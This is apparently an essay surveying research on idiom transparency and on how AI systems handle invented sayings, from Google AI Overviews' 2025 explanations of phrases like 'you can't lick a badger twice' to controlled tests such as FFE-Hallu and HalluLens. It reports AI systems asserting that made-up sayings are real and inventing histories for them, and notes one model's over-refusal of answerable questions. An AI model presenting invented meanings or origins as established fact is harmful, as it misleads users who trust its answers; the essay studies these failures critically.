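People's judgements about idioms can differ a good deal even when they are not arbitrary. Nordmann, Cleland and Bull (2014), in *Familiarity breeds dissent*, asked native and non-native speakers to rate British-English idioms on several properties, including decomposability (how far the parts of an idiom contribute to its meaning). Reliability was poor for every property, and they concluded that a person's own experience with idioms strongly influences the ratings. Vasiljevic, in *The effect of idiom familiarity and knowledge of idiom meaning*, describes a study by Boers and Webb (2015) in which the transparency ratings of language teachers who were native speakers of English differed widely, both from one another and from the ratings of language learners.

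Even perfect agreement among raters would not show that anyone could have predicted the meanings. Suppose Keysar and Bly had asked 15 people who thought "the goose hangs high" was good news to rate its transparency, and then 15 who thought it was bad news. The members of each group might have agreed closely with one another, although the two groups had opposite meanings in mind. Ramonda's raters were like just one of these groups, because they were native speakers and most would have learned the same meanings for the same idioms, along with many of the same facts about ropes and ships.

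The raters' reasons have the same limitation, because a person who knows what an idiom means can select the facts that lead to that meaning. Someone who didn't know the meaning of "I'll show you the ropes" could just as easily take it as a threat to tie somebody up, even if they knew about sailing ships. The dictionaries are not an independent check either, because their editors also knew what the idioms meant when they wrote the notes, and some raters may have learned their reasons from such notes.

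Ramonda's result still counts against the strongest version of the sceptical view. If people could connect any meaning with any words equally well, their knowledge of the world would not make some idioms seem more transparent than others. Ramonda found evidence that it does, so some known meanings probably fit their words better than others do. This does not show that anyone could have worked out those meanings from the words. That depends on how many other meanings would have fitted just as well, and the raters had no reason to think about those.

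Comparisons between native speakers and learners have a similar problem. In *Processing figurative language*, native English speakers gave English idioms an average transparency rating of 4.97, while native Arabic speakers gave them 3.57. The Arabic speakers rated translated idioms slightly higher than the English speakers did, at 3.37 compared with 3.21. We would expect the large gap for English idioms if knowing an idiom makes it seem transparent. But the gap remained after the analysis controlled for each group's familiarity with the idioms, whereas Nordmann and colleagues found that controlling for familiarity removed most differences between native and non-native ratings. Native speakers also know more about the individual words in idioms and the customs behind them, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of knowing the meaning.

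### Guessing the meaning of unknown idioms

A more direct way to find out whether an idiom's words reveal its meaning is to ask people who don't know the idiom. In *Investigating the Source of Idiom Transparency Intuitions*, Skoufaki (2008) asked advanced learners of English, who according to Vasiljevic were Greek, to guess the meanings of unfamiliar idioms. Native speakers had judged these idioms to be either high or low in transparency. Some idioms appeared in a context and others appeared alone.

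The learners produced fewer different interpretations for the high-transparency idioms than for the low-transparency ones, both with and without a context. They could not have relied on a learned meaning, so something in the phrases themselves must have limited their guesses. They also guessed the high-transparency idioms correctly more often. Skoufaki therefore supports a mixed view, in which people's sense of an idiom's transparency comes partly from the idiom itself and partly from already knowing its meaning.

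But the link between transparency and correct guessing was weak, and when the idioms were given in context, the difference in correct guesses was no longer significant. Skoufaki therefore rejects the idea that transparency is simply how well people can guess an idiom's meaning. The two findings fit together if the words of a transparent idiom lead different people to similar readings, which may or may not include the conventional one. On this account, several people can independently give the same wrong explanation of a phrase. Their agreement would come from knowing the words in it rather than the idiom itself.

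Other studies had similar results, with some exceptions. Vasiljevic taught 30 English idioms to 23 Japanese university students, most of whom had a fairly low level of English. For 27 of the idioms, Japanese has an equivalent made of different words. For example, English speakers call flattery "apple polishing", and Japanese speakers call it "sesame grinding". The students first guessed the idioms' meanings from the words, and the teacher explained any words they didn't know. They then saw the Japanese equivalents and rated how easy it was to guess the meaning of each English idiom from its parts. They rated the idioms again after lessons on them.

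Knowing what the idioms meant strongly affected the students' ratings, but the ratings did not reliably predict which idioms they had been able to guess, even though they had tried to guess each one only minutes before first rating it. A rating by someone who learned the idiom as a child is therefore unlikely to be a better guide to how hard it is to guess. However, the study had no comparison group. The students also knew the Japanese equivalents before they gave any ratings, so the first set doesn't show how transparent the idioms seemed to people who had no idea what they meant.

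Vasiljevic also describes research supporting the view that transparency is a lasting property of the idiom. Bortfeld gave native speakers of English literal translations of idioms from Latvian and Mandarin, languages they did not know, and they sorted them into the right broad categories of meaning. Nippold and Taylor (2002) found that children knew fewer idioms than adolescents and found them harder to interpret, but judged them about equally transparent. Bortfeld's result is stronger evidence because the participants could not have learned the meanings beforehand. But sorting an idiom into a broad category is much easier than saying what it means. A person could recognise that a phrase is about anger without knowing whether it describes losing one's temper or keeping it.

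People usually meet idioms in context, so Carrol and Littlemore tracked readers' eye movements to test whether context helps people understand them. Readers read idioms they knew faster than literal phrases with the same meaning, but unknown idioms slowed them down. In a second experiment, the surrounding text either supported the idiom's meaning or was neutral. Supportive text made little difference to how people read the idioms and no difference to how well they could identify the meanings afterwards. Carrol and Littlemore suggest that context helps readers choose between senses they already know but not work out a new one, for which transparency matters more.

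This seems to conflict with Keysar and Bly's experiments, in which context strongly influenced how people understood unfamiliar idioms. One possible reason is that the contexts differed in strength. A story can make an idiom's meaning so clear that the reader hardly needs the words, while a sentence that is merely compatible with the meaning leaves the reader to work out most of it.

Researchers can measure how transparent an idiom seems separately from whether people can guess its meaning. For *Phrasal Learning Is a Horse Apiece*, a study of how adults learn new idioms, the experimenters needed phrases whose meanings people could not predict. Before the main experiment, they gave 20 native English speakers 30 new idioms made of familiar words, mixed with 20 well-known ones. Participants first tried to derive the idioms' meanings from their parts alone. They rated transparency in a later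 part of the test, so the rating task could not give the answers away.

Guessing experiments come closer than ratings to what happens when a user asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar saying, since participants have to supply a meaning rather than just approve one. But Vasiljevic's students knew they were supposed to guess, so their wrong answers weren't claims to know the meaning. The idioms were also real, and each had a conventional meaning to find. When a saying has never been used, the correct response is to say that it has no conventional meaning.

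## Made-up sayings in Google's AI search answers

In April 2025, people began searching Google for sayings they had just made up. The answers came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini language models write above the ordinary search results. Tangermann's *You Can’t Lick a Badger Twice* credits the discovery to the author Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios, who noticed that searching for an invented phrase followed by the word "meaning" produced an explanation. When she tried "peanut butter platform heels", AI Overviews linked the phrase to a scientific experiment that used peanut butter to help show how diamonds form under high pressure.

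The British historian Greg Jenner then tried "you can't lick a badger twice". AI Overviews called it an idiom and said it meant that you can't trick the same person twice. Engage Web's *Why are these FAKE phrases fooling Google’s AI Overviews?* reproduces Jenner's post, dated 23 April. Within days, reporters at several technology sites got similar answers with phrases of their own.

### Where the badger's meaning could have come from

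"Lick" usually means to pass the tongue over something. Informally it also means to defeat, as in "we licked them four-nil", which is the closest of its ordinary senses to "deceive". "Can't" and "twice" add the idea that something works once but not again. Together the words mean roughly "you can't beat a badger a second time", which doesn't involve deception. The most likely source of the idea of deception is a proverb with the same pattern, "fool me once, shame on you; fool me twice, shame on me".

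The idea of deception could also have come from the word "badger". Green's Dictionary of Slang records "pull the badger" as American underworld slang for carrying off a confidence trick. It also describes a prank in which a newcomer pulls on a rope, expecting a badger at the other end, and gets a chamber pot. But anyone who already has the meaning "deceive" in mind can find support for it in the words, as Keysar and Bly's participants did with the goose. The same words could just as well mean that nobody who has fought a badger is fit to fight another. All of this is an interpretation of the published answer, and it can't show what the model drew on.

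Tangermann's test with his own name is better evidence that a familiar saying can supply the meaning. According to a well-known line, people who can't love someone at their worst don't deserve them at their best. Tangermann searched for a version with "my Victor" in place of the worst and "my Tangermann" in place of the best. AI Overviews explained "Victor" as someone's lowest point and "Tangermann" as their good qualities. A victor is a winner, so the negative meaning comes from the word's position in the well-known line, not from the word itself. In another case, from Tom's Guide's *Google AI is now hallucinating idioms*, the answer compared "don't milk the ghost cow" to "beating a dead horse". Explanations like these draw on whole sayings as well as on the parts of the expression.

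Other answers gave each word its own meaning. The software developer Simon Willison made up "a swan won't prevent a hurricane", and AI Overviews explained it as meaning that some events are too powerful for anyone to stop, with the hurricane standing for something overwhelming and the swan for something "small, harmless, and insignificant". But swans are large birds, and people tend to associate them with grace or bad temper. The swan was simply the only thing in the saying that could represent weakness in contrast to the hurricane. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* has an even clearer example, in which AI Overviews suggested that the fish in "you can't golf without a fish" was a golf ball, because of its shape.

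Whoever explained the name of the Roman dessert *grattachecca* did much the same thing by giving *checca* the one meaning that would complete the story. Aftermath's *AI Has Come For The Horse In The Hospital* objects that people don't treat language this way, giving the example of a comedian's line about a horse in a hospital, which audiences understand without assigning a meaning to each noun. That may be true of people enjoying a joke, but people explaining an idiom often do match its words with meanings, as with "spill the beans".

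### Interpreting a saying, claiming that it exists and giving it a history

An answer about an unknown saying can do three separate things:

- It can interpret the words.
- It can assert that the saying exists.
- It can supply a history.

Claiming that people already use a made-up saying is fabrication, and so is giving it a history. Interpreting the saying is not fabrication by itself, since somebody who said "a swan won't prevent a hurricane" might well mean that some things are beyond our control.

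A word or two can be enough to imply that a saying exists. AI Overviews called the badger phrase an "idiom", which implies that it has a settled meaning among English speakers. It called the golf phrase a riddle or a play on words, which implies less, because anyone can make up a play on words.

Histories are easier to recognise. In *WIRED*, Brian Barrett reported that AI Overviews treated "never throw a poodle at a pig" as a proverb with a biblical derivation. The linguist Arnold Zwicky quotes the passage in *Hallucinated proverbs*. The biblical saying about casting pearls before swine comes from a verse that also warns against giving holy things to dogs. If the answer drew on that verse, it gave the poodle proverb the history of a different saying.

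Some of the other invented histories also contain something true. A scientist in Germany has made diamonds from peanut butter, though this has nothing to do with shoes. When Tom's Guide searched for "always pack extra batteries for your milkshake", AI Overviews attributed it to the film *There Will Be Blood*, which has a famous line about a milkshake. The story about *bistro* is similar, since Cossacks were in Paris in 1814.

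Many of the answers came with links, which could make a saying look as if it were in real use. The two links in Willison's answer led to articles about "black swans", a term for rare and unforeseen disasters, and one of the articles was about a hurricane. For "milk the thunder", SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* found that the cited page never mentioned the phrase and instead explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" as two separate idioms. When SAN repeated the search later, the sources were completely different.

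These links make AI Overviews harder to compare with a person or with a language model working alone. Google (2024) describes AI Overviews as very different from chatbots, and they are supposed to be based on the top web results. Some of the familiar parts in an explanation may therefore come from pages the search engine found rather than from the model's training.

Repeated searches also sometimes produced different explanations. A reader of Zwicky's blog asked twice about "you can't get a song out of Mitzi". The first answer described Mitzi as stubborn and traced the saying to a supposed meaning of the name, "bitter". The second described someone very quiet and said the saying had no specific origin, but still called it a common idiom. These two interpretations are fairly close, but in Tangermann's article the same words, "the bicycle eats first", led to one answer about cyclists eating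 enough carbohydrates and another about learning to balance.

### Google's response and a partial defence

Google replied on 24 April in a statement printed in Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025). It said that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available, and that AI Overviews sometimes appear "in an effort to provide helpful context". Google called these cases "data voids", meaning searches for which the web has little relevant information, and said it had made changes so that AI Overviews would appear for fewer of them.

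Google had given a similar explanation a year earlier, when AI Overviews recommended eating rocks. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* that hardly anyone had written seriously about the question, so the system relied on a satirical article. But no page about licking badgers twice existed, so a shortage of good sources may explain why the system had nothing to summarise, but not why it called the phrase an idiom. Android Authority also noticed that the results page for a made-up phrase showed no results for the exact wording. This was a reason to doubt the phrase, but the summary on the same page didn't mention it.

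Android Authority's *Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025) partly defends these explanations. New expressions appear all the time, and people often mishear or misremember old ones, so a search engine that refused to interpret unfamiliar phrases would be less useful. The article calls the interpretations "not half bad" in substance and mainly criticises their presentation, because users can't tell whether Google is citing somebody or guessing. This seems right. Google could have offered the same reading of the badger phrase and added that it had found no record of the phrase.

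It is also hard to be sure that a saying is new. Zwicky recalls a 2024 comic strip in which a teenager invents the idiom "had the radish". The proverb scholar Wolfgang Mieder recognised it as an expression that some people in Vermont already used to mean that something is done for. Finding no search results for a phrase is therefore a good reason to express doubt, but it does not prove that nobody has used it.

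A commenter on Slashdot went further and argued that many people, like Google's system, would try to explain "a loose dog won't surf" if asked about it in the street, because they would assume it was a real idiom. That is plausible, given how Skoufaki's learners responded to unfamiliar idioms, but people would be unlikely to add that the saying came from the Bible.

### What the examples leave uncertain

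Reporters easily reproduced the behaviour in late April 2025, but the examples can't show how common it was, because nobody counted the searches that produced no explanation. People shared the funniest answers and had little reason to post a search that returned nothing. SAN notes that not every random phrase triggered an explanation. When Zwicky tried "Mama doesn't do the frug", he got only information about the frug, a dance, and a suggestion that he might have meant "do the drug".

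The wording of the searches also mattered. Adding "meaning" to a phrase presupposes that it has one, much as Rosemeyer's questionnaire led participants to expect that some of the word origins were correct. Some of the invented histories were answers to searches that asked for one. The search for Mitzi produced no AI Overview with "meaning" alone, and an explanation with a history appeared only after the reader accepted Google's suggestion to add "origin". Laptop Mag's *Google's AI Overview is hallucinating again, this time with hilarious fake idioms* (2025) advised readers to add "backstory".

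Publishing an example can spoil it for later tests. When Zwicky searched for "a loose dog won't surf", which *WIRED* had already printed, AI Overviews cited the *WIRED* article and described the phrase as a playful idiom that AI Overviews had invented. It gave the phrase's meaning, then added that it had no real meaning. The badger phrase now has a documented history too, though not as a proverb, so anyone who repeats that search today is no longer testing an undocumented phrase. Researchers need new phrases and a count of every answer, as in controlled tests such as *FFE-Hallu* (2026), which measures how models handle invented Persian idioms and proverbs.

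### Later systems

Even in 2025, at least one system interpreted the badger phrase without claiming that it was a real saying. According to a *PC Pro* article, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o replied that the phrase wasn't common, suggested a few meanings based on similar idioms, and asked for more information.

Tom's Guide's *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots*, online by April 2026, tried "I've got ketchup in my pocket and mustard up my sleeve" on three chatbots. ChatGPT defined it as being chaotic but prepared and claimed it had caught on among young people on social media. Google's Gemini replied that it was not a standard idiom, then interpreted it as a joke based on "an ace up your sleeve". Anthropic's Claude replied that it was not an established expression and declined to define it. Only ChatGPT's answer contained fabrication, but one phrase is too few to show how often any of the three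 chatbots would fabricate.

Broader tests also point to improvement, at least for some models. BullshitBench measures whether models object to nonsensical questions, and Arena describes a version with 100 of them from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Towards the end of that year, new Claude models began objecting more than 70% of the time. Arena concludes that developers can train models to do this, and that making models larger isn't enough. However, none of the questions were about sayings, and an absurd question about finance may be easier to recognise than a plausible proverb.

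The evidence about AI Overviews is less direct. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,326 searches using the SimpleQA questions, in which accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. Google disputes the results because some of the reference answers are wrong and another AI model did the grading. In any case, SimpleQA questions have answers, so high accuracy on them is little evidence of how AI Overviews respond to questions that have none.

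AI Overviews still had trouble with unusual phrases in 2026. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal for a search*, reports that a user searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that treated the words as a personal message. In October, Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, found that AI Overviews still appeared for searches that matched no web page. For one string that looked like a bad typo, the reply suggested "a typo or random keyboard input" and asked what the user had meant. That is a sensible response, but Schwartz didn't test invented sayings, which, unlike a random string, contain familiar words from which to build an explanation.

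## Controlled tests with expressions that do not exist

In a controlled test, researchers choose the expressions in advance, put all of them to the model and record every answer. They can therefore calculate an error rate, which they can't do from the Google searches that people shared in April 2025. They can also change one feature of an expression at a time, such as whether its parts are familiar, and see whether the model responds differently.

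### New combinations of familiar words

A model can sometimes interpret a new expression from its parts without fabricating a meaning. English speakers join nouns freely, and somebody who hears "chocolate crocodile" for the first time can reasonably take it to mean a chocolate in the shape of a crocodile. Two early studies tested how well GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, could interpret such compounds.

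Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, collected 105 compounds that were rare on the web or absent from it, and asked both GPT-3 and paid online workers to paraphrase them. Workers then judged the results, accepting 84% of GPT-3's paraphrases and 73% of the human ones. On compounds in common use, GPT-3 reached 96%. The human score is probably too low. Those who wrote paraphrases earned 12 cents per compound and nothing for one they skipped, so they had a reason to submit quick guesses. The judges also rejected some human paraphrases that Coil and Shwartz found reasonable.

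GPT-3 wrongly defined a chocolate crocodile as "a large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa", which leaves out "chocolate". To find out how much GPT-3 was copying, Coil and Shwartz searched a large collection of web pages for runs of three to five words from its answers. Correct answers shared more wording with the web than incorrect ones did for common compounds, but less for rare compounds. GPT-3 therefore seems to have put together many of its correct readings of new compounds itself, although a three-word match is weak evidence of copying.

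*Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds* (Li, Carlson and Potts, 2022) investigated what such readings depend on. Earlier experiments had shown that people interpret new compounds like "stew skillet" and "swamp squash" according to what the second noun names. If it names a manufactured object, they usually take the first noun to describe how somebody makes or uses that object. If it names something natural, they usually take the first noun to describe an essential property, such as where it grows. GPT-3 gave the same kinds of readings in similar proportions, and in the best setting its pattern had a correlation of 0.93 with the human one.

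Li and colleagues then replaced both nouns with meaningless strings and defined them in the prompt, for example "gmtomflxri" as a tropical yellow fruit and "putrlv" as a piece of furniture. The correlation fell to 0.105, and GPT-3 sometimes reversed the two parts, treating what should have been a banana table as a kind of banana. GPT-3 may therefore have relied on what it had learned about particular words rather than on a general distinction between natural and manufactured things.

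Familiar parts clearly helped GPT-3, as they helped the people who turned "asparagus" into "sparrowgrass". But the experiment can't show that GPT-3 needed them more than people do, because Li and colleagues compared its answers about meaningless strings with people's answers about ordinary nouns. People might also have trouble with strings like "gmtomflxri putrlv".

### Telling fake idioms from real ones

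Idioms and proverbs are different from new compounds, because a model also has to know whether people use them. *FFE-Hallu* tests whether models can tell real idioms and proverbs from fake ones in Persian. It has 600 items, 200 for each of three tasks: rejecting fakes, producing a real expression from its meaning, and finding the Persian equivalent of an English expression. The researchers tested six models, all from the first half of 2025 or earlier. They constructed the fakes in four ways:

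- **Word perturbation** changes one important word. "The moon won't stay behind the clouds" becomes "The sun won't stay behind the clouds".
- **Semantic inversion** keeps the structure and reverses the meaning. "A wise enemy is better than a foolish friend" becomes "A foolish friend is better than a wise enemy".
- **Structural mimicry** puts new content into a typical proverb pattern, such as a contrast or a cause and its effect. The paper prints no example, but an English one might be "the longer the rope, the quieter the goat".
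- **Cultural fabrication** invents a saying around a well-known figure, custom or object. The paper prints no example of this either. In English it might be "even Robin Hood paid the miller".

The researchers wrote the perturbed and inverted sayings by hand and used GPT-4o to draft the rest. Native speakers checked that none of the fakes appeared in dictionaries or ordinary use.

Each model then judged every fake twice, once when asked whether the expression was fake and once when asked whether it was real. A wrong answer to either question meant the model had accepted the fake as real. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the error rates and the published share of fakes on which a model's two verdicts agreed.

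| Model | Wrong, "fake-detection" prompt | Wrong, "real-confirmation" prompt | Average | Rejected both times | Accepted both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 78.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 4.5% | 20.75% | 62% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% | 21% | 59.5% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 3.5% | 33.25% | 36% | 2.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45% | 61.75% | 20% | 43.5% |
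| Gemma3-27B | 94.5% | 72% | 83.25% | 4.5% | 71% |

The averages range from 14.5% for GPT-4.1 to 83.25% for Gemma3-27B, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 61.75%, but they combine two kinds of failure. Gemma3-27B accepted most of the fakes however the question was put. DeepSeek-V3 was wrong about 126 of the 200 fakes under one prompt and about 7 under the other. It accepted only 5 both times and contradicted itself on 123, so its errors came mostly from the way it responded to the question.

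A model that contradicts itself in this way is giving the same one-word answer to opposite questions. Whether DeepSeek-V3's usual word was "yes" or "no" is unclear, because the main text and the appendix of *FFE-Hallu* attach the names of the two prompts to opposite questions. According to the main text, the fake-detection prompt asks whether the expression is fake. The 63% error rate then means that DeepSeek-V3 answered "no" to that question for 63% of the fakes and "yes" for 37%. According to the appendix, the same prompt asks whether the expression is real, so the 63% would be "yes" answers. The two versions give these results for DeepSeek-V3, where a perfect model would answer "yes" to the first question every time and never to the second:

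| | "Yes" to "Is it fake?" | "Yes" to "Is it real?" |
|---|---|---|
| If the main text is right | 37% | 3.5% |
| If the appendix is right | 96.5% | 63% |

DeepSeek-V3 tended to answer "no" if the main text is right, and "yes" if the appendix is right. When someone asked whether a fake saying was real, it would wrongly confirm it 3.5% of the time in the first case and 63% in the second. The same uncertainty affects all six models, because they all did worse under the same prompt.

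The main text's version appears several times, including next to the results, so the mistake is more likely in the appendix. If so, four of the six models rarely confirmed a fake when asked directly whether it was real, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemma3-27B did so often. The high acceptance rates of those two are the safest finding in the table because they occurred under both prompts.

The low rates are harder to interpret. The detection task contains only fakes, so a program that rejected every expression would get a perfect score. The task can't distinguish a model that can tell fake Persian proverbs from real ones from a model that rejects anything unusual. The researchers could have added the 200 real expressions they had already collected for another task and counted how many each model rejected.

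The task also tests recognition rather than explanation. Asking whether a saying is fake warns the model that it might be, whereas people who searched for the badger phrase followed by "meaning" gave no such warning. A model might reject a saying when asked whether it is real and still explain it when asked what it means, so these acceptance rates don't show how often the six models would have invented an explanation.

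The models generally did better on word perturbations and cultural fabrications than on inversions and structural mimicry. An inverted proverb contains all the words of the real one, so a model that recognised the words without checking their order would miss the change. Recognising familiar words can't explain the errors on structural mimicry, which borrows no words from any particular proverb. The familiar sentence pattern may have been enough to cause those errors.

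### Inventing idioms and words

In the second task of *FFE-Hallu*, models had to supply a Persian idiom or proverb for a given meaning. When the meanings came from a dictionary, GPT-4.1 gave a correct expression 60.5% of the time and a non-existent one 20.5% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented the fewest expressions, at 15%, and Qwen3-235B the most, at 69.5%. The remaining answers were real expressions with the wrong meaning. A Persian idiom for someone who feels superior to others is about a special thread spun separately, but one model offered "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom.

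Translation from English was harder. The share of non-existent expressions ranged from 25% for GPT-4.1 to 94% for Qwen3-235B, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 31%. These figures include word-for-word translations of the English, which the researchers counted as inventions because they had asked for an established equivalent. Both tasks also pushed models to answer, because the prompts presupposed that a suitable expression existed and didn't offer the option of giving none. The prompt for producing an idiom from its meaning told models to output only the expression.

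Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented few idioms in the second task, translation, but accepted many fake ones in the first. Qwen3-235B rejected most fakes in the first task, yet almost all the idioms it produced in translation were fake. Success at recognising real idioms is therefore poor evidence that a model can produce them. It may be equally poor evidence that a model can explain them, since it has to produce explanations too.

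Some of the invented expressions were altered versions of real ones. In a line from the Persian classic *Golestan*, "The teacher's strictness is better than the father's love", a model replaced "strictness" with "beating". People also change the wording of sayings in folk etymology, but the resemblance is limited because "beating" is related to "strictness" in meaning rather than sound.

In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and a smaller "Mini" version translate two science articles and a technical talk from English into Irish. GPT-4 made up 21 nouns and verbs that do not exist in Irish, and Mini made up 52. About 71% of GPT-4's inventions and 40% of Mini's followed Irish rules of spelling and word formation. The researchers call these well-formed inventions "confabulations", which adds another technical meaning to that word.

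For "windmill", Mini produced *gaothmhoill*. The first part is *gaoth*, "wind", and the second is *moill*, "delay", with its first consonant changed as Irish requires in compounds. *Moill* looks and sounds like "mill". Danish speakers did something similar when they turned "camomile flower" into "camel flower". In both cases a familiar native word replaced a foreign one because the two had similar forms, and the result made little sense.

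GPT-4 based other inventions on meaning. Archaea are single-celled organisms whose name comes from a Greek word for "ancient", and GPT-4 called them *Seanríochtaí*, "old kingdoms". To translate "we sequenced", it took *sraith*, "sequence" or "series", and added the correct past-tense ending. Castilho and colleagues note that many of the inventions resemble what learners of Irish do when they don't know a word.

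The models may have coined words for a similar reason. In a pilot test, they invented no words when translating ordinary news articles, but did when translating scientific and medical texts with many unfamiliar terms. But the researchers also encouraged the behaviour. They told the models to translate everything except names and to add no comments, and when a model left a word in English, they asked again and named the word. A human translator under these instructions might coin a word too, and would have no way to mention it. The percentages are rough, since they are based on 73 words from three texts.

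Dalberg's Danish speakers thought they were repeating a name they had heard, whereas Mini was given the English word "windmill" and had to supply an Irish counterpart. So although *Gaothmhoill* looks like the product of a folk etymology, Mini's situation was closer to that of a translator or a language learner.

### Using models to judge the answers

Native speakers had to read every answer in the production and translation tasks of *FFE-Hallu*. Because this is slow, *FFE-Hallu* also tested whether GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could classify the answers instead, using web search to help establish whether an expression existed. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels on 58% to 76% of answers, depending on the task and on which model had written them. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on somewhat more, 65% to 79%. Two native speakers working independently agreed on 83.5% to about 96%.

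Raw agreement can be high by chance when one label is very common, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.55 for GPT-4.1, from 0.15 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.58 to 0.87 between the native speakers.

The judges did worst on the translations by Qwen3-235B. Native speakers classed 94% of these as non-existent expressions, so a judge that gave every translation that label would have agreed with them 94% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 59% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73%. As the share of invented expressions rose, GPT-4.1 often classed non-existent expressions as real ones with the wrong meaning. Such a judge makes the error the test is meant to count, and would make a model that invents many expressions look better than it is.

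### Asking for descriptions of things that do not exist

A test in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) inspired the detection task in FFE-Hallu. The earlier test is closer to what users do, because it asks for information rather than a verdict. It gave 13 models requests such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica," an animal that does not exist. The researchers made 8,000 such names by recombining words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. Language models invented another 1,950 names for businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. A model failed if its answer treated the thing as real.

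All 13 models failed more often on the recombined names. GPT-4o accepted 66% of them and 19% of the invented businesses, events and products, while Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 60% and 13%. One passage in the paper reverses this difference, but the table is clear. We would expect this difference if recognisable parts encourage a model to explain. For example, *lusitanica* means "Portuguese", so the name suggests where the animal lives. Biologists name species this way, and reading the parts of a real name often gives a correct answer.

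But the two sets of names differ in more than their parts. There are so many real species and medicines that an unfamiliar name is quite likely to belong to one of them, so a name's absence from a model's training data is weak evidence that the name is invented. To isolate the effect of the parts, researchers would need to compare meaningful animal names with meaningless ones.

Bang and colleagues also measured how often the models declined questions they should have been able to answer, which the Persian detection task did not check. Llama-3.1-405B was the best at rejecting false names, accepting 11% of the recombined ones and 2% of the others. But it also declined 57% of short factual questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 4% for GPT-4o, so some of its caution about non-existent animals is probably a general reluctance to answer. Such reluctance is a problem for users who ask about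 a genuine idiom and want an explanation.

Medical researchers have planted false terms in questions because somebody might act on the answer. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontics questions to five models in May and June 2026. The newest was Claude Opus 4.5, and none could search the web. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a non-existent brace system among real ones or a made-up skull measurement.

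An automatic check found no expression of doubt in 175 of the 225 answers to these questions, or 78%. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed doubt in 42% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 in 9%. According to Allaf and Ozcan, 27% of the answers to questions with an invented element contained something that could change a patient's treatment, compared with 2% of the answers to the other questions. The rate was similar whether the question was about the invented thing (29%) or mentioned it in passing (25%).

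These rates depend heavily on how the software classified the answers. It searched them for 36 patterns of cautious wording. If a question contained an invented element, the software could count an answer as a fabrication when it had at least 500 characters and matched none of the patterns. A long answer that firmly denied that a brace system existed could therefore count as a fabrication if it used none of the expected phrases. The scoring method also partly explains the gap between 27% and 2%, because the software could record an invented treatment only for questions with an invented element. The study provides better evidence that models often answer such questions without showing doubt than it does of how often their answers would harm patients.

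A model's guess at the meaning of an unknown saying can be useful, unlike a guess about how to fit an unknown dental device.

### How often newer models guess

Most of these tests used models that were one or more generations old by late 2026. Figures for current models cover a related tendency, guessing at factual questions instead of declining to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis (2025) says the test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises wrong answers, so that a model can't improve its main score by attempting every question. The company defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model guessed at, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

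OpenAI's models have improved on this measure, though not steadily. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a rate of 59% in November. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of only 4% in the company's October results. An acceptance rate from 2025 is a poor guide to what any particular chatbot does now, because rates differ this much even between models from the same autumn.

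A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In results from early September, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. This very small model presumably declines to answer nearly everything it doesn't know, which must be most of the test. Artificial Analysis deals with this problem by reporting accuracy separately. A detection task made up entirely of fakes has the same problem.

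The guessing rates also concern factual questions, not idioms. When a model doesn't know a date, the question gives it nothing to build one from, but the words of an unfamiliar saying always suggest some meaning. Gemini 4 Argon might therefore decline almost every factual question it can't answer and still explain an invented proverb.

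## Tests with real idioms and real word origins

A model can't have learned the meaning of an invented saying, so its explanation has to come from the words or from similar sayings. A correct answer about a real idiom is harder to interpret, because the model could give the same answer whether it read the meaning in a dictionary or worked it out from the parts.

### Idioms that models have memorised

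Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, tried to separate these possibilities with MIDAS, a dataset of 64,660 idioms and proverbs in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who reviewed definitions of hallucination.) Four models had to choose each idiom's meaning from five options. The four wrong options were meanings of other idioms, two chosen because they resembled the idiom's wording and two because they resembled its true meaning. Each model answered every question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and got credit only if it was right all three times. Random guessing would earn credit for fewer than 1 idiom in 100.

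The researchers tested which idioms a model had memorised by removing the last word of each and asking the model to supply it. A model that completes "every cloud has a silver" with "lining" has probably memorised the idiom. They excluded very short idioms and those whose last word the model could guess from only part of the idiom.

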